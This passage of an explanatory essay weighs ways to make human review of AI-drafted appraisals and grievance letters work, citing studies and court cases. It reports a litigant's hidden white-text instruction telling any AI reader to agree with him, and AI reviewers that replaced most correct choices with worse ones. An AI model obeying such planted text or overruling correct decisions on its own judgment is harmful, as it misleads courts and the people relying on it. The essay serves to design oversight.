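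Suppose that two years later Priya's employer has to cut one of two analysts and scores both out of 20, partly on past appraisals. A panel reads that she "should strengthen her management of deadlines" and takes off a point. Her colleague was also late twice, but his manager did not mention it. Priya loses her job by that one point. Her manager could have corrected the sentence in a minute by looking at his notes when he signed the review, but he has since left the company and nobody has kept the notes.

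The error can also appear to gain support over time. If next year's manager gives the chatbot the old review as background, the new draft may state that Priya "continues to need support with deadlines", even if she has not been late since. A panel might then take the second review as confirmation of the first, although both are based on one late report and a broken server.

Errors that flatter the employee also do damage. An employer that promotes Priya because her review says she was "ready to lead a project" is relying on an endorsement her manager never gave. An employer that wants to dismiss someone for poor work will struggle to explain three years of favorable reviews. Humphreys warns that employees under a lenient manager can go without the help they need to improve until a new manager arrives.

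Priya is the person most likely to notice that the outage is missing, and she can mention it at the appraisal meeting. But if her rating is a 4 and her bonus is safe, she has little reason to argue about one sentence on deadlines. She may not think about that sentence again until the panel reads it.

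## Ways to make review work

The misleading sentence about Priya's deadlines survived because her manager never compared the draft with his notes. Showing him each note beside the sentence based on it might have helped, whereas telling him to be careful might not have. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins argues that "human review" refers to several safeguards, and that an organisation relying on it should explain what the reviewer can see, check and stop. This is the opinion of a British public-sector practitioner, but the advice is sound because a measure that prevents one failure may not prevent another.

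### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers are less swayed by an AI's output if they form their own view before seeing it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt. In the last case, where the rating contradicted the witnesses, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after.

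Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the AI's rating too. When they had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, against 34.2% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few adopted the AI's wrong rating, but the published counts imply that 32 of the 74 people who had judged first settled on "medium", which also counted as wrong. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, the AI was wrong in three cases. At the same step, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others got all three right.

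*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar effect among pathology experts, who on average moved their estimates about halfway to the AI's. Time pressure strengthened the effect. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is as accurate as the expert. But an expert who estimates 40% and sees an incorrect AI estimate of 60% would end up at 50%.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first and AI should give a second opinion, with a third person settling disagreements. The third person is essential because, in their experiments, wrong opinions from the AI led people to change judgements that had been right. The decide-first rule for grievances avoids this problem if the model never proposes a finding, but it takes extra reading time and fails if the handler glances at a draft before writing her note.

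Lighter measures may help a little. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, but the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

### Prompt rules and a human checkpoint

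An office can also try to prevent errors by telling the model not to invent anything. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) compared this instruction with human review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tailored ten synthetic résumés to job advertisements, producing 60 résumés under each condition, and another company's model counted the unsupported claims.

Without safeguards, 96.7% of the résumés contained an unsupported claim, with an average of 6.8 each. Strict rules in the prompt cut the average by 86%, to 0.92, but half of the résumés still had at least one unsupported claim. Human review cut the average by 59%, from 6.88 to 2.82, and left 75% of the résumés with at least one. The reviewer removed some types of error more often than others.

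| Unsupported claim | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity details | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Items on a list of things the candidate lacked | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Altered claims | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifiers, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| Other new claims | 244 | 111 | 55% |

These figures describe one reviewer, Takano, who had a fixed checking order and a list of every fact in each résumé, which is more help than most managers get. Rewriting a résumé also encourages exaggeration in a way that compiling a chronology of emails does not, so the rates will not apply to grievance letters.

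An office should use the rules, since they take almost no effort to adopt. Takano did not test the rules and the reviewer together. Most of the unsupported claims that remained under the rules were plausible new ones, and the reviewer removed about 55% of such claims, so the combination might leave roughly 0.4 unsupported claims per résumé if the reviewer stayed as alert with fewer errors to find. Waiting for a better model looks less promising, because Claude Fable 5, a newer model, produced unsupported claims in 90% of résumés when it was not given the rules.

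### Linking each statement to its passage

Linking each sentence to a page of the file makes errors faster to find. Takano recommends software that lines up each sentence with its source and flags missing qualifiers, because people overlook them. With the source alongside, Priya's manager would have seen "Not sure yet" next to "ready to lead a project".

The link must lead to something more reliable than the draft. Hopkins describes a court case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated transcripts carried the name and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies. A link to an AI summary of an interview can also falsely reassure a reviewer if the summary is wrong, so the link should lead to the recording or to notes the witness has approved.

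Links to sources fail if the reviewer treats a page number as proof, and they cannot reveal omissions. To find omissions, an office needs a list of every allegation, interview and disputed email in the file, with the paragraph of the draft that deals with each one. An item with no paragraph beside it may have been omitted. Someone who knows the case should write the list, because a model that left the second witness out of the letter may also leave her out of the list.

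### Asking for reasons to agree

The Home Office's rule for its immigration tool gives reviewers an incentive to agree, because only disagreement requires reasons. Requiring reasons for both would remove that incentive, but what reviewers are asked to write also matters. The Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order* requires anyone who uses AI in a court filing to certify, in set words, that they have verified its accuracy. Set words make it easier to hold the signer responsible, but anyone can copy them without checking the filing.

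A better question for the head of department would be "What evidence counts most against this finding, and why did it not change the result?" She can't answer it from a letter that leaves out the contrary evidence. At three minutes a letter, the question would take 78 minutes in a week of 26 letters, a little more than the time for one letter. The question can still fail, because she might ask a model for the answer or invent a justification for a finding she has already accepted. Asking it before she opens the draft would reduce the second risk.

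### Planting known errors

An office can also use the planted errors described earlier as a basis for bonuses to estimate how many errors reviewers miss, because it knows how many there are to find. The errors reviewers catch do not show this on their own. Waiting for natural errors gives a much poorer estimate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which an ordinary sample of 100 outputs contains only two defects, so one miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

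Suppose an office plants 40 errors and its reviewers catch 26. The estimated detection rate is 65%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to allow for chance in a small sample, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is 0.65, *n* is 40 and *z* is 1.96. This gives a range of about 50% to 78%.

If real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, reviewers miss between about a fifth and a half of them. Suppose they caught 52 real errors in the same period. At a catch rate of 65%, the drafts contained about 80 real errors (52/0.65), and reviewers missed 28. Using the ends of the interval instead, the number missed could be from 15 to 53.

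The small sample also makes it hard to detect improvement. If the reviewers caught 32 of 40 the next year, the rate would be 80%, but the increase could easily be due to chance. Measuring the rate to within five percentage points would take about 350 planted errors.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for the fact that planted errors could be easier to find than real ones, as this invented breakdown of the same 40 illustrates.

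| Type of error | Planted | Caught | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 20 | 19 | 10% |
| Misleading quotation | 12 | 6 | 30% |
| Omitted evidence | 8 | 1 | 60% |

With this mix of real errors, reviewers would catch only about 32% of them, well below the bottom of the interval. The office should therefore report each type separately, although eight omissions are too few for a precise estimate. The interval for omissions runs from 2% to 47%.

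Reviewers who know that a test is under way may also look harder than usual. That extra care is a benefit if errors are planted continuously, but a catch rate from one test week is weak evidence of how reviewers perform during the rest of the year. The 65% rate doesn't measure how well reviewers check findings on credibility unless some of the planted errors were credibility findings that the file could not support.

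Before the letters go out, someone must also remove the 14 planted errors that the reviewers missed. Using separate dummy cases avoids this, but reviewing 40 of them at 68 minutes each takes about 45 hours.

### Auditing signed letters

A random audit is a way to find real errors that reviewers missed. Someone who had no part in the cases takes a random sample of all approved letters, not just those that led to appeals, and compares each with its file.

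Suppose an auditor checks 25 of a year's 500 letters and finds a serious error in two. The estimated rate of serious errors is 8%, with an uncertainty interval from about 2% to 25%. The audit takes a lot of time, since reading 25 files of 200 pages each takes around 167 hours. A sample of this size can reveal a high error rate, but it is far too small to show that the letters are nearly free of error.

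An office is more likely to catch errors if it samples more heavily from letters that reject complaints, since those may get the least attention. It must then weight the results before estimating an error rate for all letters. The auditor should read the file before the letter, to avoid anchoring and to notice what the letter leaves out. Calling a few of the employees would also help, because they may name a witness who is missing from the file. Under the ICO's draft guidance, an audit can supplement the review of each decision but cannot replace it.

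### Capping the caseload

None of these measures works if the reviewer has no time. Naito cites research on patent examiners who were allowed less time for each application once they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Naito's argument for limiting the flow of work instead of hiring more reviewers depends on growth. If the hours of review needed grow by 30% a year, twice as many reviewers can keep up for only ln 2/ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Growth would cancel out even a permanent 95% cut in the work after 11.4 years. A cap on admitted work stops the growth. In Naito's proposal, an institution scores each submission on things it can count, such as pages and citations, and admits submissions until their scores reach a limit. The scoring doesn't require anyone to judge the content, so it takes no reviewer time and cannot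 hallucinate.

This argument applies where anyone can submit documents, as at a patent office. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The number of grievances an employer receives is limited by the size of its staff, though an ombudsman open to the public is closer to Naito's case. The evidence is also theoretical, as it comes from simulations with assumed values. In these, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone, but most simulations lost that advantage if the scheme's effect wore off within about six years.

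An employer should cap the drafts sent to each reviewer rather than the number of complaints it accepts. The cap should be in hours, because 26 short letters and 26 letters with 200-page files are very different workloads. A cap causes delays, which can be serious for someone waiting to learn whether she still has a job. It can also fail without anyone noticing if managers send the excess drafts to someone who signs faster.

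### Sending the version that someone checked

Review only helps if the office sends the version that was reviewed. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a lawyer filed a petition with Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal that cited a nonexistent case and misdescribed real ones. He said he normally has AI write the first draft and then verifies every citation. He said he had done so this time and removed the false citations, but made his final edits in the wrong version and so filed the AI's original draft. The court held that this did not excuse him, even if true, and referred him to the state bar.

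Software can easily stop an office from sending a different file from the one someone approved. It calculates a short code from the approved file and blocks any file whose code doesn't match. Changing even one character changes the code, so a late correction needs fresh approval. This is inconvenient, but it can catch errors that a model introduces while softening the tone. The code shows which file someone approved, but not whether they reviewed it. Takano's system recorded such codes, and Takano still approved one of the 60 résumés without reviewing it.

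The Florida court also read the version that the lawyer said he had meant to file. That version contained no invented material, but it still left out the controlling law, settled since at least 1979, under which the court had no jurisdiction. Checking every citation had not revealed the missing cases.

Sometimes the reviewer and the model read different text in the same file. Hopkins describes a litigant in Connecticut who hid an instruction in his filing, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that read it to agree with him. The court was not using AI, so the trick failed. An office that summarises complaints with AI could first convert them to plain text and show the reviewer the same text as the model.

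### Can an AI do the checking?

An AI checker does not get bored and can check a letter against 200 pages in minutes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as checkers, using 4,551 judgements on 19 tasks. Each task gave the checker a restaurant recommended by another AI, a list of requirements and some customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement. The researchers varied the account of how the other AI had reached its recommendation, from none to a long one claiming that every step had been verified.

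The checkers caught at least 99% of the errors whatever the account said, but the account changed how they judged correct work. Where the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the checkers wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with the most elaborate one. The worst model's rate rose from 58% to 96%, and the model was almost as confident when wrongly rejecting a recommendation as when rightly accepting one. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

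Labelling each review with its restaurant cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. An office can easily do the same by labelling each passage of evidence with the person and allegation it concerns. The office should also give the checker the letter and the evidence without the drafting model's description of how careful it was.

False alarms matter more when most drafts are sound. If 10% of 1,000 letters are wrong, and a checker catches nearly all of those but also rejects 60% of the sound ones, it flags about 640 letters, of which 540 are fine. A person who finds that five warnings in six are groundless will probably stop reading them. The high detection rate is also less impressive because the review that revealed each error was always on the screen. The test included no errors that depended on absent evidence, such as a missing witness.

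An AI checker can do more damage if it has the power to make changes. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), two small models reviewed another model's choice among seven policies, and each replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. Ali then allowed a change only if the reviewer supplied evidence that the original choice broke a fixed rule and the replacement did not, and software could verify that evidence. This protected every correct choice, but it also blocked improvements to choices that were permissible but not the best. Making the reviewer fill in a longer record did not reliably help. An office should therefore let an AI checker point to a sentence and a page, and leave the change to a person.

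The deeper limit is that the drafter and the checker may make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. In general the share is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each misses and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% get through. With a perfect correlation it is 20%, and the second check adds nothing.

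Shared evidence produces this correlation even between unrelated models. Suppose 30 of 100 errors arise because someone left half the emails out of the file. A checker that works from the same file and catches 90% of the other errors leaves 37 errors, and adding a second such checker still leaves about 31. A model from another company may avoid the first model's characteristic errors, but it would still lack the missing emails. Agreement between checkers is therefore weak reassurance, and Jarmak points out that two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time.

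An office can test an AI checker by planting errors in documents, and a checker that reliably finds wrong dates leaves the reviewer more time for the findings. Naito objects to AI checking on principle, because someone must verify the verifier. Testing is a way to do that, but Naito is right that a person who relies on an untested checker approves work that nobody has reviewed.

### Keeping some tasks away from the model

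The surest way to keep an AI's mistakes out of a finding is for a person to write it, as suggested earlier for grievances. In an appraisal, the manager would write the rating and the reasons for it.

Some unusual cases may also be unsuitable for AI drafting. Four of Takano's résumés described people with two specialities. The further apart the specialities were, the more often the model inflated roles or responsibilities, from 12 alterations for a designer who also wrote software to 36 for a German lawyer who also worked in translation. There was one résumé at each distance, so these results only hint at a pattern. A complaint that mixes pay, disability and a disputed promotion might lead to similar errors.

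Keeping AI out of a task gives up the time it would have saved, and the restriction is hard to enforce when managers can use a chatbot at home.

### Omissions and judgements

The measures are much stronger on checkable facts than on anything else.

| Measure | Checkable facts | Omissions | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Some help | Helps if she reads the file | Helps, until she sees a rival AI verdict |
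| Prompt rules | Strong help | Little help | Little help |
| Links to the file | Strong help | Need a list running from file to letter | Show the evidence, not its weight |
| Reasons for agreeing | Little help | Help if they must cover contrary evidence | Help |
| Planted errors | Measure detection | Measure it, if planted | Only for findings the file plainly rules out |
| Random audit | Finds errors | Finds those visible in the file | Gives a second opinion |
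| Caseload cap | Gives time | Gives time | Gives time |
| Version control | Preserves corrections | Preserves corrections | Preserves corrections |
| AI checker | Strong help | May help within the file | Doubtful |
| No AI drafting | Removes AI errors | Removes AI errors | Makes a person reach the finding |

Several entries in the last two columns rest on reasoning rather than experimental results, because the experiments mostly used errors with a known answer. No measure in the table reliably finds a witness the investigator never interviewed. The employee might know of one, so the handler could send her the list of evidence before deciding, as well as the list of issues before the interviews. This adds perhaps a week, and an employee who is ill or afraid of her manager may not reply.
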